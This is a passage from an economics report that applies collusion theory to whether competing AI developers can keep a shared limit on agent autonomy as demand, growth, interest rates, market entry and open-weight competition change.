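The numerator covers one full cycle, and dividing by 1 − δ² adds up all the later cycles. Multiplying out gives

δ(1 − ε) + 2δ²(1 + ε) ≥ 1 + ε.

At ε = 0.5, the lowest δ that satisfies this is about 0.63, compared with 0.60 when high and low demand come at random. With the largest possible swings, ε = 1, the thresholds are 0.71 and 0.67. Collusion is much easier at the low point. At ε = 0.5, a δ of about 0.28 would be enough there if the firms could count on colluding in every later period.

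Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that predictable fluctuations hinder collusion more than random ones. That is true in this example, but it depends on how fast demand falls. If demand moved between the same two extremes in a smooth wave lasting 20 periods, the threshold would be about 0.58, lower than for random shocks. Collusion would then be hardest to sustain halfway down, where demand is average but falling quickly.

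### Why the two results agree

Fabra points out in a footnote that Haltiwanger and Harrington's result is closer to Rotemberg and Saloner's than it looks. If demand is independent from one period to the next, firms should expect it to fall after a period when it is unusually high.

In both models, the limit is under the most strain when the future-to-present ratio, F, is low. With independent shocks, this happens whenever current demand is well above average. In a known cycle, it happens when the periods just ahead are poor compared with today's. The models differ only in what firms expect to follow. For the two firms with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.60, F in a period of high demand is exactly 1 with random shocks, which is just enough. With alternating demand, it is 0.875, because the next period is certain to be poor.

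*Endogenous Firm Competition and Cyclicality of Markups* (2018) makes a similar point about markups, the margin of price over cost. In models of implicit collusion, whether markups move with the business cycle or against it depends on output growth.

A permanent, one-time fall in demand can also break the limit if developers expect it. Suppose the four developers learn that some of their customers will leave for good next period, reducing market size by a share x. In the running example F becomes 4(1 − x), so the limit fails if x is more than a quarter. It fails as soon as the developers learn of the loss, before sales fall. Once the customers have gone and demand is constant again, F returns to 4, and the smaller market could support the same limit. If the developers were more patient, with δ = 0.95, market size would have to fall by about 84% to break the limit.

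### High demand that tends to last

Real demand usually lies somewhere between independent shocks and a fixed timetable. A busy month makes another busy month more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose market size is 200 in busy periods and 80 in slack ones, and each period has the same chance of being followed by another of its kind. In the running example, F in a busy period is then

- 2.67 if a slack period always follows;
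- 2.80 if the chance of another busy period is 50%, as with independent shocks;
- 3.00 if the chance is 75%;
- 3.33 if it is 90%.

The limit therefore survives busy periods only if at least three in four lead to another. Persistence helps, as Rotemberg and Saloner themselves expected.

Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, proved that Rotemberg and Saloner's result still holds when demand shocks are correlated over time: prices move against demand, provided that the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain condition. A blog summary, *Kandori (1991)* (2005), describes two situations in which that condition is met.

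One arises when δ is only just above 1 − 1/n, the lowest value at which n price-setting firms can collude. The firms then hold industry profit constant at the monopoly profit of the weakest market, so they must charge a lower price when the market is strong. Because profit doesn't vary, it makes no difference whether strong periods tend to come together. The six-period cycle comes close to this at δ = 0.76. Market size multiplied by the limit's strictness stays between 94 and 99 in periods 2 to 6, although market size ranges from 100 to 150. As δ falls towards 0.75, the product approaches 70 in every period.

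The result also holds when firms are very patient and very numerous, so that δ approaches 1 while (1 − δ)n stays the same. Such firms look so far ahead that their expected future profit depends almost entirely on the long-run average of demand. A run of good or bad periods hardly changes it, so it is practically independent of today's demand, as Rotemberg and Saloner assumed. For example, (1 − δ)n is the same for four firms with δ = 0.8 as for 80 firms with δ = 0.99.

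No one expects there to be 80 leading developers of AI agents. But a few patient developers could be in much the same position if their limit added very little to profit, because T would then be high despite their small number. Outside such cases, persistence weakens the link between high demand and strain. Khan and Strathearn describe Kandori's conditions as special.

### Demand that switches between fast and slow growth

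In all these models, demand keeps returning to the same levels. Bagwell and Staiger dropped that assumption in 1997. In their model, the market switches at random between phases of fast and slow growth, and demand has no normal level to return to. *Countercyclical Pricing in Customer Markets* (Bagwell, 2004) uses the same growth process and explains how it works.

Demand is always in a fast-growth or a slow-growth phase. Each period, it is multiplied by the growth factor for its phase, and there is a fixed chance of switching from each phase to the other. If the two chances of switching add up to less than 1, growth rates are positively correlated, so fast growth now makes fast growth next period more likely. If they add up to more than 1, growth rates are negatively correlated, and fast growth now makes fast growth next period less likely. Future demand is always proportional to current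 demand, so the current level cancels out of the firms' calculation, as it does when demand is constant. Demand affects the calculation only through the current phase and what it implies about future growth.

Bagwell and Staiger found that collusive prices are at least as high in fast-growth phases as in slow-growth phases if growth rates are positively correlated over time, and no higher if they are negatively correlated. The same reversal appears in the running example if market size either grows by 10% or shrinks by 20% each period.

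| Chance that a phase continues | Correlation of growth rates | F in a growing period | F in a shrinking period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | negative | 2.87 | 3.27 |
| 50% | none | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 80% | positive | 4.05 | 2.87 |

If demand growth is positively correlated over time, a limit at full strength holds during growth and fails during decline. It fails during growth if the correlation is negative, because developers then expect the market to shrink next. Positive correlation seems the more natural assumption. Bagwell cites estimates that growth in American national output is positively correlated over time, though these are weak evidence about a market as new as the one for AI agents.

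Developers may have less reason to keep a limit after learning that their market will grow by 5% a period instead of 20%, even though sales are still rising. Whether the limit then fails depends on how large the gap between F and T was before the news.

Bagwell's later model shows that the effect on prices depends on who does the punishing. In it, customers know what each firm charged in the past and stop buying from one that raised its price unexpectedly. If growth rates are positively correlated, the lowest prices firms can sustain are lower in fast-growth phases, the opposite of Bagwell and Staiger's result. In both models, firms that expect growth will give up more today to protect their future sales, and in the later one they give up the chance to charge more. A developer whose customers would leave if it broke a promised limit on autonomy would likewise have most to lose while it expected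 its market to grow.

A temporary surge in demand can break the limit even during a growth phase. Bernhardt and Rastad note that the 1997 model also allows for brief, independent shocks on top of the underlying growth. In the bottom row of the table, F is 4.05 in a growing period. A one-period rush that raised demand by more than 35% without changing its later path would push F below 3, and the limit would fail.

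## Does rapid growth that firms expect to continue make the limit easier to keep?

If demand is growing and everyone expects this to continue, a firm that breaks the limit gains in one market but loses in later ones that are all larger. In the simplest model, growth has exactly the same effect as patience.

### Steady growth

Ivaldi and colleagues show this for two price-setting firms in a market that grows at a constant rate g. Market size is M today, M(1 + g) next period and M(1 + g)² in the period after that, so collusion is worth to each firm

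M/2 × [1 + δ(1 + g) + δ²(1 + g)² + …].

This is the sum for constant demand with δ(1 + g) in place of δ, so the condition δ ≥ 1/2 becomes δ(1 + g) ≥ 1/2, or

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 + g)).

For n firms, the threshold is 1 − 1/n divided by 1 + g. The table gives the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion.

| Firms | Demand shrinks 10% a period | Constant demand | Demand grows 10% | Demand grows 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
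| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 10 | none | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Ten firms can't collude at all in a market that shrinks by 10% a period, because they would need a discount factor of 1.

The same substitution works for an autonomy limit. The future-to-present ratio becomes

F = δ(1 + g) / (1 − δ(1 + g)),

and the condition that F is at least T becomes δ(1 + g) ≥ T/(1 + T). In the running example, T is 3, so δ(1 + g) must be at least 0.75. With δ = 0.8, this means that 1 + g must be at least 0.9375. The limit therefore survives any steady decline slower than 6.25% a period. Growth of 10% a period raises F from 4 to 7.3. In a market of 100, a deviator still gains 15, but it later loses about 37 instead of 20.

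Permanent growth can also sustain a limit that would fail in a flat market because it adds too little to profit. With w at 0.22, where T is 5, the market must grow by at least 4.2% a period for the limit to hold, and with w at 0.24, where T is 15, it must grow by at least 17.2%.

When δ depends only on the interest rate R, the ratio simplifies to F = (1 + g)/(R − g), the formula investors use to value a share whose dividend grows at a steady rate. The limit's strength therefore depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. At an interest rate of 25%, growth of 10% narrows the gap from 25 percentage points to 15 and nearly doubles F.

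These results assume that growth attracts no new developers and that breaking the limit wins no lasting lead.

### Growth faster than the interest rate

The formula no longer applies when δ(1 + g) reaches 1, which happens when the market grows as fast as the interest rate. Each later period is then worth at least as much today as the one before it, so their total value is infinite. Any limit that raised joint profit would hold, however small the increase and however large a deviator's initial gain.

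This conclusion is unrealistic because it depends on growth that never ends. At δ = 0.8, the critical growth rate is 25% a period, and a market growing at that rate would be about 70,000 times as large after 50 periods. Young markets often grow faster than the interest rate for a while, but none can do so forever. The strength of the limit therefore depends on the whole path of growth, not just the current rate.

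Correia da Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Sustaining collusion in markets with entry driven by balanced growth*, analyse collusion without assuming a constant growth rate. They define the value of the market as the discounted sum of current and all later market sizes. When the number of firms is fixed, their condition for collusion replaces δ(1 + g) with δ times the ratio of the next period's market value to the current period's. Collusion is hardest to sustain in the period when this value grows least or falls most.

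A market's value can grow much more slowly than its sales. If everyone already expects rapid growth, today's value includes most of it, so the value rises little when the growth arrives.

For an autonomy limit, it is easier to work with F directly. Next period's market is 1 + g times as large as today's, and the periods after it are worth F times as much as next period. So

F today = δ(1 + g)(1 + F next period).

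Developers can start from a date after which they expect demand to be steady, then work backwards.

### Growth that slows down

The examples from here to the section on interest rates are this report's own calculations. They apply the recursion to the running example, with δ = 0.8 and invented growth rates.

Suppose demand grows by 80% in the first period, then by 50%, 25% and 10%, and then stays constant. Once demand is constant, F is 4. Just before the growth of 10%, F is 0.8 × 1.1 × (1 + 4) = 4.4. Just before the growth of 25%, it is 0.8 × 1.25 × (1 + 4.4) = 5.4. The same calculation gives F for the earlier periods.

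| Period | Market size | Growth to next period | F | Largest share a deviator could win without breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 12.5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 180 | 50% | 7.7 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 270 | 25% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 338 | 10% | 4.4 | 0.47 |
| 5 and later | 371 | none | 4.0 | 0.45 |

Growth helps most at the start. In period 1, lifting the limit alone is worthwhile only if the developer would win more than 87% of the market, compared with 45% in the mature market. The higher threshold could be useful early on, because many customers in a young market haven't yet chosen a developer and might all go to the one with the least restricted agent.

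But the margin shrinks quickly, and F falls throughout even though demand never falls. Sales grow by 80% after period 1, but the value of the market, as Correia da Silva and colleagues define it, grows by only about 16%.

The limit must also hold once growth is over. If w were 0.22 instead of 0.20, T would be 5, and the limit would fail in the flat market from period 5 onwards, where F is only 4. A developer in period 4 knows this, so it has nothing to lose by breaking a limit that is about to end anyway. The limit therefore fails in period 4 and, for the same reason, in periods 3, 2 and 1, even though growth is fast in those three periods and F exceeds 5.

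A graded limit fails too, because loosening it leaves T at 5 under the proportional assumption. If everyone knows that growth will end, it gives extra protection only to a limit that the mature market would support anyway.

In standard theory, any F above T is enough to sustain the limit, and a larger margin makes no difference unless something erodes it, such as a surge or a loss of patience. Bruttel tested this in the laboratory with price-setting pairs in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* and found support for the view that collusion is more stable when the discount factor is further above its threshold. If developers behave the same way, fast growth could make a limit more reliable even when a flat market would be just enough to sustain it.

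### A fall that everyone sees coming

Now suppose demand follows the same path up to period 5, then falls by 40% and stays there. All the developers know this from the start. At the peak, F is 0.8 × 0.6 × (1 + 4) = 2.4, which is below the required 3. A deviator would gain 56 and later lose only 45, so developers can't keep an all-or-nothing limit at the peak and have to suspend it.

Developers can resume the limit after the fall, when demand is constant and F is 4 again. But as in the six-period cycle, they have less to lose in earlier periods because they expect the suspension.

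A developer that breaks the limit in period 4 starts to lose by it only in period 6. The discounted sum of market sizes from period 6 onwards is 223 × 5, or about 1,114. Discounted back two periods to period 4, that is 0.8² × 1,114 = 713, which is only 2.1 times period 4's market size of 338. This is too small to sustain the limit in period 4, so period 4 doesn't count towards the loss from breaking the limit in period 3 either.

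| Period | Market size | Change to next period | F, all later periods | F, only periods when the limit is kept | All-or-nothing limit | Strictness of a graded limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +80% | 10.1 | 3.6 | kept | 100% |
| 2 | 180 | +50% | 6.0 | 2.5 | suspended | 100% |
| 3 | 270 | +25% | 4.0 | 2.1 | suspended | 100% |
| 4 | 338 | +10% | 2.99 | 2.1 | suspended | 94% |
| 5 | 371 | −40% | 2.4 | 2.4 | suspended | 80% |
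| 6 and later | 223 | none | 4.0 | 4.0 | kept | 100% |

The limit fails in the three periods before the peak and at the peak. It holds in period 1 because the market is so small then that demand will be more than twice as large even after the fall. Developers therefore have enough to lose, although they must wait five periods to lose it. Fast growth does not guarantee restraint, since developers can't keep the limit in period 2 even though demand is about to grow by 50%.

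A graded limit is far easier to sustain. Under the same proportional assumption, developers need to loosen it by only 6% in period 4 and 20% at the peak. Because some restraint remains in every period, developers always have something to lose by breaking the limit earlier. Developers who expect a bust would have good reason to prefer a cap on run time to an all-or-nothing rule.

The all-or-nothing result also requires developers to be very confident that the limit will return. They keep it in period 1 only because they expect everyone to restore it after four periods without it. If they thought the chance of this was below about 82%, the limit would fail in period 1 too.

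At the extreme, developers may be certain that no one will restore the limit after the peak, for instance because customers have become so used to unrestricted agents that a limit would no longer raise profit. Each developer then breaks the limit at the peak because it has nothing to lose by doing so. In period 4, developers know that the limit will fail at the peak and never return, so they have nothing to lose by breaking it then either. The same reasoning applies in periods 3, 2 and 1, so the limit never begins.

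Neither faster growth nor greater patience prevents this. Growth multiplies the later loss, but here that loss is zero. A graded limit fails in the same way, since developers can't sustain even a slight restriction at the peak.

If restraint can resume, whether the limit holds depends largely on how sharply demand falls. Spread over ten periods, the same 40% decline is about 5% a period, less than the 6.25% the limit can survive. F never falls below about 3.2, and the limit holds throughout. Patience also matters, since at δ = 0.95, F would be 11.4 even just before a sudden 40% fall.

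### A fall that no one can date

Developers may suspect that a boom will end in a bust without knowing when. Suppose demand grows by 25% a period, but in each period there is a chance p that it will instead fall by 40% next period and then stay constant. With δ = 0.8, the product δ(1 + g) is exactly 1 while growth lasts. The recursion gives

F = (1 − p)(1 + F) + 2.4p, which rearranges to F = 1/p + 1.4.

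F is 11.4 if the chance of a fall next period is 10%, 6.4 if it is 20%, and 3.4 if it is 50%. The limit fails only if developers think a fall next period is more than 62.5% likely. After the fall, F is 4, so the limit still holds. This bust suspends the limit for four periods when everyone foresees its date, but would not interrupt it if it came without warning.

The possibility of a bust also does less damage when restraint could never resume, because developers have no known last period to reason backwards from. F is then (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that growth ends next period, and the limit holds as long as p is no more than 25%. The limit would still end when growth did, but until then each developer would have something to lose by breaking it.

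At the same growth rate, a boom that firms expect to be long therefore makes the limit easier to keep than one they expect to be short. Bagwell and Staiger find a related effect in *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, where collusive prices swing more widely when firms expect fast-growth phases to be shorter and slow-growth phases to be longer.

However, the uncertainty has to be shared. If one developer believed that demand would fall by 40% next period, its own F would be 2.4, whatever its rivals believed. If developers had equal market shares and faced the same temptation, the most pessimistic one would break the limit first. A public forecast of a bust could make all of them pessimistic at once, even if it turned out to be wrong.

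### Interest rates and the discount factor

So far, δ has stayed the same while demand changed. In practice, δ moves with interest rates and each firm's chances of survival. *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) studies price-setting firms that face constant demand but a discount factor drawn independently each period, which they learn before setting prices. Dal Bó mentions two other things that can affect δ: the chance that a product will become obsolete and the time it takes to detect cheating.

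A higher δ today gives later losses more weight, so firms can sustain a higher price. If the average δ is below 1 − 1/n, they can't collude at all. If the average is at least 1 − a/(n − 1), where a is the lowest possible δ, they can charge the monopoly price in every period. If the average is between those two values, they charge the monopoly price when δ is high and a lower price otherwise.

More surprisingly, fluctuations in δ reduce collusion even if the average δ stays the same. A very high δ can't raise profit above the monopoly level, but a low δ reduces it. Fluctuations therefore lower average profit, which weakens the threat of punishment in every period.

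*Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002), a longer version of the same study, gives examples for two firms. If δ is equally likely to take any value between 0.50 and 0.55, the firms can always charge the monopoly price. If it ranges from 0.40 to 0.65, the average is the same, but they must charge less whenever δ is below about 0.49. If it ranges from 0.10 to 1, the average is higher, at 0.55, but by Dal Bó's formula the firms earn only about 78% of monopoly profit on average.

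In the running example with constant demand, F in a period with an unusual discount factor is that period's δ divided by 1 minus the average δ. If the average is 0.8, the limit survives a temporary fall in δ as long as the current δ is at least 0.6. It survives a permanent fall only if δ stays at or above 0.75. A brief rise in interest rates is therefore less dangerous than a permanent one, whereas a brief surge in demand is more dangerous than a permanent rise. Dal Bó explains that high discount factors support collusion both now and later, while high demand now works against it.

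A developer's own finances can matter more than the market interest rate. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance each period that it will run out of money and close. Its effective discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and its F in a flat market falls from 4 to about 2.6, so it would break the limit. If the market grew by just over 4% a period, the developer would keep the limit.

Evidence from real cartels gives some support to the idea that impatience breaks collusion. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) covers 524 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Its main analysis, of the 247 with enough data, found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. Their earlier study of international cartels found little effect of market interest rates but a strong effect of financial weakness in individual member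 firms. Both samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, and the authorities ended many of the American ones.

Forsbacka, Le Coq and Marvão (2025), in *Cartels as Shock Absorbers*, found the opposite in Sweden, where cartels were legal for most of the postwar period. Between 1947 and 1993, more cartels formed and fewer dissolved when interest rates were higher. They interpret cartels as a way for firms to cope with economic instability. One possible explanation is that expensive borrowing lowers w, what each firm earns from competing after restraint ends, by enough to outweigh the fall in δ.

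Debt could also matter, since a heavily indebted firm may need money now. *Capital Structure Under Collusion* reports that firms carry less debt relative to their assets while they belong to a cartel, which fits the idea that low debt makes cartels more stable. But collusion could also be what lowers the debt, because it brings in profits that firms can use to pay it off.

Low interest rates also have an effect that works against restraint. A firm that breaks an agreement may have to invest before it can serve the customers it hopes to win, and low rates make that investment cheaper. Lenhard's *Cartel Stability in Times of Low Interest Rates* combines this with the greater patience that low rates give firms, and concludes that cartels are least stable at intermediate rates and more stable when rates are low or high. Data on 615 firms supported the theory. The investment effect could be strong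 for AI developers, because a developer that lifted the limit would need more computing capacity to run longer tasks for more customers. Cheap funding would then raise d, the share a deviator can win, as well as δ.

Funding and expected demand are also likely to move together, since investors who expect a smaller market will be less willing to finance the firms in it. Suppose developers expect demand to fall by 20% next period and then stay constant. At δ = 0.8, F is 3.2, and the limit holds. If demand were constant but a funding squeeze reduced δ to 0.72 for one period, F would be 3.6, and the limit would still hold. If both happened at once, F would be 0.72 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.88, and the limit would fail.

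## What if growth brings new developers, or breaking the limit wins a lasting lead?

Steady growth makes a limit easier to keep if the same developers stay in the market and the advantage from breaking the limit ends once rivals respond. Either assumption could fail in a young market. Growth attracts new firms, which weakens its stabilizing effect. A developer that sells unrestricted agents even briefly may also gain customers, data or technology that its rivals can't take back. If that lead is large enough and grows with the market, faster growth instead gives each developer more reason to break the limit.

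### A fifth developer

Ivaldi and colleagues say that growth makes collusion easier only "for a fixed number of market participants". Where new firms can enter easily, they think growth may well hurt collusion more than it helps.

Suppose a fifth developer joins the four in the running example and also keeps the limit. Each developer then earns 0.20 of market size instead of 0.25. If lifting the limit still costs the industry a fifth of its profit, w falls from 0.20 to 0.16. A deviator that still takes 0.40 gains 0.20 at first and loses 0.04 in each later period, so T rises from 3 to 5. With δ = 0.8 and constant demand, F is only 4, which is less than T, so the limit fails. Growth of about 4.2% a period would be enough to sustain it.

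| Developers | Share of each under the limit | w | T | Growth needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3 | none |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 5 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 7 | 9.4% |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 11 | 14.6% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15 | 17.2% |

The table may be too pessimistic, because a deviator might not earn 0.40 in a market with more developers. In the original example, the deviator takes a fifth of its rivals' profit. If that proportion stayed the same, a deviator among five developers would earn 0.36, T would be 4, and the limit would just hold in a flat market.

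On the table's figures, a market growing by 10% a period can support a limit among six developers but not seven, so growth helps only if it doesn't bring in too many developers. The new developers may also stay after growth ends, and five developers in a flat market can't keep the limit. If they all know in advance when growth will stop, they can't keep it before then either.

### The Airtours case

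European competition authorities have usually regarded growth as an obstacle to collusion. In 1999 the European Commission blocked a merger between Airtours and First Choice, which sold package holidays in Britain. The merger would have left three large operators in the market for short-haul holidays, and the Commission expected them to compete less. According to *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008), the Commission listed low demand growth and high barriers to entry among the features that would help the three operators hold back from competing.

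The Court of First Instance annulled the decision in 2002. It found that the market had shown a "clear tendency to considerable growth over the last decade" and had no significant barriers to entry. If the large operators offered too few holidays, other firms could supply more. Growth was only one factor in the ruling. The court set three conditions for a finding of collective dominance and held that none was met, according to Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002).

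The Commission and the court disagreed about how fast the market was growing, but both assumed that growth makes collusion harder. The simplest models imply the opposite. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that the authorities were thinking of new firms entering the market, while the models keep the number of firms fixed.

### Breaking an agreement to delay a rival

Vasconcelos found another way in which entry can undermine collusion. In his model, two firms choose how much to produce in a market that grows at a constant rate. A third firm can enter whenever it likes by paying a one-off cost, and the other two then include it in their agreement. In units that grow with the market, each firm earns per period

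- 1/9 if two firms compete;
- 1/12 if three firms collude;
- 1/16 if three firms compete.

Each of the original firms would therefore rather compete with one rival than collude with two. If one of them breaks the agreement just before a third firm is due to enter, the newcomer expects lower profits and waits. Until the newcomer enters, the deviator earns 1/9 per period, more than the 1/12 it would have earned by cooperating, so the punishment leaves it worse off only after that.

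After entry, the three firms can collude fully if δ(1 + g) is at least 4/7 (about 0.57). But for a range of values above 4/7, the original two can't collude at all before entry. Their agreement would fail in the last period before entry, and because both firms foresee this, it fails in every earlier period too. Only very fast growth makes the future valuable enough to prevent this. In Vasconcelos's numerical example, collusion fails before entry for a much wider range of growth rates and discount factors than it succeeds for throughout.

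In *Demand Growth, Entry and Collusion Sustainability*, Capuano (2002) had earlier concluded the opposite, that growth helps collusion both before and after entry. In his main model, firms compete on price, so profits vanish once collusion breaks down, and so a deviator gains nothing by keeping a rival out. The newcomer enters only if it expects collusion to continue, because otherwise it could not recover its entry cost. Capuano also considers firms that choose quantities, and calculates that after a breakdown the newcomer would wait to enter until the market was a third larger. But he then assumes growth so fast that the wait hardly matters.

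Harsher punishments also remove the motive to delay entry. Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2014), in *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, kept the set-up of the 2008 model but let firms punish a deviator so severely that its expected profit from then on was zero, even if entry was delayed. The required value of δ(1 + g) is then 1/4 after entry and 3/19, or about 0.16, before it. For firms that set prices, the two values are 2/3 and 3/5. Correia da Silva and colleagues (2016) show that the same distinction explains the conflicting results when growth isn't constant. Collusion is harder before entry if firms choose quantities and punish by returning to ordinary competition, and harder after entry if they set prices or punish more severely.

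An autonomy limit seems closer to the first case, because developers would still earn good profits after everyone lifted it. In the running example, four developers without the limit earn 0.20 each, the same as each of five earns with it. A developer that breaks the limit just before a fifth arrives therefore loses nothing until the fifth is there.

If the limit breaks, how long the newcomer waits to enter depends on growth. It can expect 0.16 of market size without the limit and 0.20 with it, so if it has a fixed entry cost to recover, it will wait until the market is 25% larger. At 5% growth, that takes four or five periods. In a market of 100, the deviator gains 15 by breaking the limit, and a four-period delay reduces its later loss from 21 to about 10, less than its gain, so the limit fails. At 10% growth, the newcomer waits two or three periods. Even after a three-period delay, the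 deviator's loss is about 20, more than its gain, so the limit holds. Growth of 5% would thus be enough for five developers to keep the limit, but not for four who expected a fifth.

This motive disappears if the newcomer would enter on the same date anyway. A large technology company that wanted its own agents for strategic reasons might pay little attention to whether its rivals had lifted a limit.

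### Newcomers that reject the limit

These models assume that the newcomer joins the agreement. A new developer could instead sell the unrestricted agents that the established firms won't.

Suppose the fifth developer does this and takes 0.40 of market size. Even if total profit doesn't fall, the other four earn only 0.15 each, less than the 0.16 they would earn by lifting the limit themselves, so they would give up the limit even though none of them had broken it. Vasconcelos finds a similar result for two firms that keep colluding while a third acts independently. Each of the two earns 1/16, the same as if all three competed, so they gain nothing by colluding.

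A newcomer that is very different from the established firms may also be hard to bring into an agreement. Brandao, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Asymmetric Collusion with Growing Demand*, find that if the newcomer's efficiency differs greatly from that of the established firms, collusion can't last without payments between firms. Patient firms can solve this by bargaining over how to divide the joint profit, but rival AI developers would struggle to do so without appearing to run a cartel.

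Alternatively, the established firms could threaten to punish any newcomer as if it had broken the agreement. Correia-da-Silva and colleagues show that a sufficiently severe threat keeps newcomers out at no cost, if the newcomers believe it. But they may doubt it, because once a newcomer has entered, the established firms do better by sharing the market than by fighting. Lifting an autonomy limit would also be a weak threat, since the newcomer would still earn 0.16. Some cartels have punished outsiders much more harshly. In the 1990s, European makers of district heating pipes hired away key employees of an outsider, Powerpipe, and agreed to boycott its customers and suppliers.

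Even a newcomer that doesn't stay can weaken restraint. In a model by Ivaldi and colleagues, an outsider enters with probability µ each period, stays for that period only, and drives the price down to cost. This doesn't change the gain from deviating, but it reduces the future profits a firm gives up by deviating, because outsiders would have wiped out some of them anyway. Two price-setting firms then need a δ of at least 1/(2 − µ), which is 0.56 if µ is 20%. In the running example, if outsiders forced the developers to suspend the limit in more than a quarter of future periods, the limit would fail in the other periods too.

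### How closely open-weight models follow

The established developers have the least control over agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever builds such an agent can leave out the approval step. If open-weight models were as capable as the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, a limit among developers of closed models would lead customers to switch to open-weight ones. Fewer customers would switch if open-weight models were less capable, which would give the limit some protection.

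Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, was 177 days behind. Several other major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

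The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, but the gap varies with the task and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Public tests may therefore make open models look better than they are.

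For an autonomy limit, the most relevant comparison between open and closed models is the length of the tasks they can complete. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models can handle tasks that would take a person 8 to 12 hours, and open ones reach the same level about four months later. For tasks under eight hours, Mozilla considers either kind good enough. Developers whose limit affected only the longest tasks would therefore face little competition from open models for a few months at a time, but they would face it immediately if the limit interrupted ordinary work.

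To sell an agent, a company needs technical capability, computing power and customers who trust it. But it doesn't have to train a leading model first, so a growing market could attract sellers of unrestricted agents much faster than it attracts new leading laboratories.

### The risk of being displaced

New technology can threaten restraint even if no one enters. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two price-setting firms and a chance ρ each period that one of them makes an innovation so large that it drives the other out. Either firm is equally likely to succeed. Collusion then requires

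δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 1/2,

so the risk of displacement lowers the effective discount factor from δ to δ(1 − ρ). The condition is the same if the innovation comes from an outsider that replaces both firms.

The innovator's profit, however large, cancels out of the condition because each firm has the same chance of winning it whether or not it has broken the agreement. The condition still depends on the chance that the market in its present form will end, which leaves less time for a punishment to work.

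In the running example, δ(1 + g)(1 − ρ) must be at least 0.75 for the limit to survive. With constant demand, this holds as long as ρ is no more than 6.25% a period. If a period is a month, that is a 54% chance of displacement within a year, so the limit could withstand a good deal of technological risk. Growth of 10% a period would raise the maximum ρ to about 15%.

Ivaldi and colleagues nevertheless list innovation, entry barriers and how often firms interact among the factors that can decide whether collusion is possible at all. They rank demand growth lower, among those that matter when the others don't settle the question. They conclude that antitrust authorities need to worry less about collusion in markets driven by innovation.

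### A lead that outlasts the punishment

The prize no longer cancels out if breaking the limit improves a developer's chance of winning it. More generally, a deviator may keep some of its advantage after every rival has responded, for several reasons:

- customers have built the deviator's agent into their systems, and changing supplier is costly;
- the deviator has learned from long unsupervised sessions that its rivals could not observe;
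- its own researchers have used unrestricted agents to develop the next model sooner.

Let a be the extra share of market size that the deviator earns in every later period. It then earns w + a after its rivals have lifted the limit, while it would have earned 1/n if everyone had kept it. Its loss in each later period is 1/n − w − a, so the required ratio becomes

T = (d − 1/n) / (1/n − w − a).

In the running example, T is 0.15/(0.05 − a). A lasting gain of 0.02 raises T from 3 to 5, as adding a fifth developer would, and a gain of 0.04 raises it to 15. As long as a is below 0.05, the deviator loses in each later period, so growth still helps.

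At a = 0.05, the deviator earns 0.25 in each later period, the same as it would have earned under the limit, so growth makes no difference.

If a is above 0.05, a developer that breaks the limit is better off in every period. If a is 0.07, for example, it gains 0.15 of market size at first and 0.02 in each later period. Growth enlarges the later gain, so higher expected growth makes a developer want to break the limit more. Greater patience has the same effect because it gives the later gain more weight.

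The lead needn't be enormous. After everyone has lifted the limit, the industry earns 0.80 in total, and the deviator's share of that must rise from an equal 25% to just over 31% to reach the turning point. If the limit added less to profit, a smaller lead would be enough. The turning point is 0.01 when w is 0.24, and 0.04 when there are five developers and w is 0.16. Entry therefore makes the reversal more likely and also raises T.

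If all the developers lift the limit at once, no one gains a lead and all lose. Growth also increases this joint loss. In a fast-growing market, the developers would gain more from an enforceable agreement, but would find it harder to keep one that nobody enforces.

### When a lead cannot be bought off

Ivaldi and colleagues' model of unequal costs shows the same reversal for a firm that already has a lead. Suppose customers will pay up to 10 for a product that costs one firm 2 to make and the other 7. If both firms charge 10 and split a market of 100 units equally, the lower-cost firm earns 400. In a price war, it sells all 100 units at just under 7 and earns almost 500. Because it earns more in a price war, the threat of one can't deter it from undercutting its rival, and the extra profit grows with the market. Ivaldi and colleagues note that a firm with a better product is in much the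 same position as one with lower costs.

The weaker firm can sometimes sustain cooperation by giving up customers. In this example, the lower-cost firm would cooperate if it received about 73% of the market, and the weaker firm would accept the rest if δ were at least 0.73.

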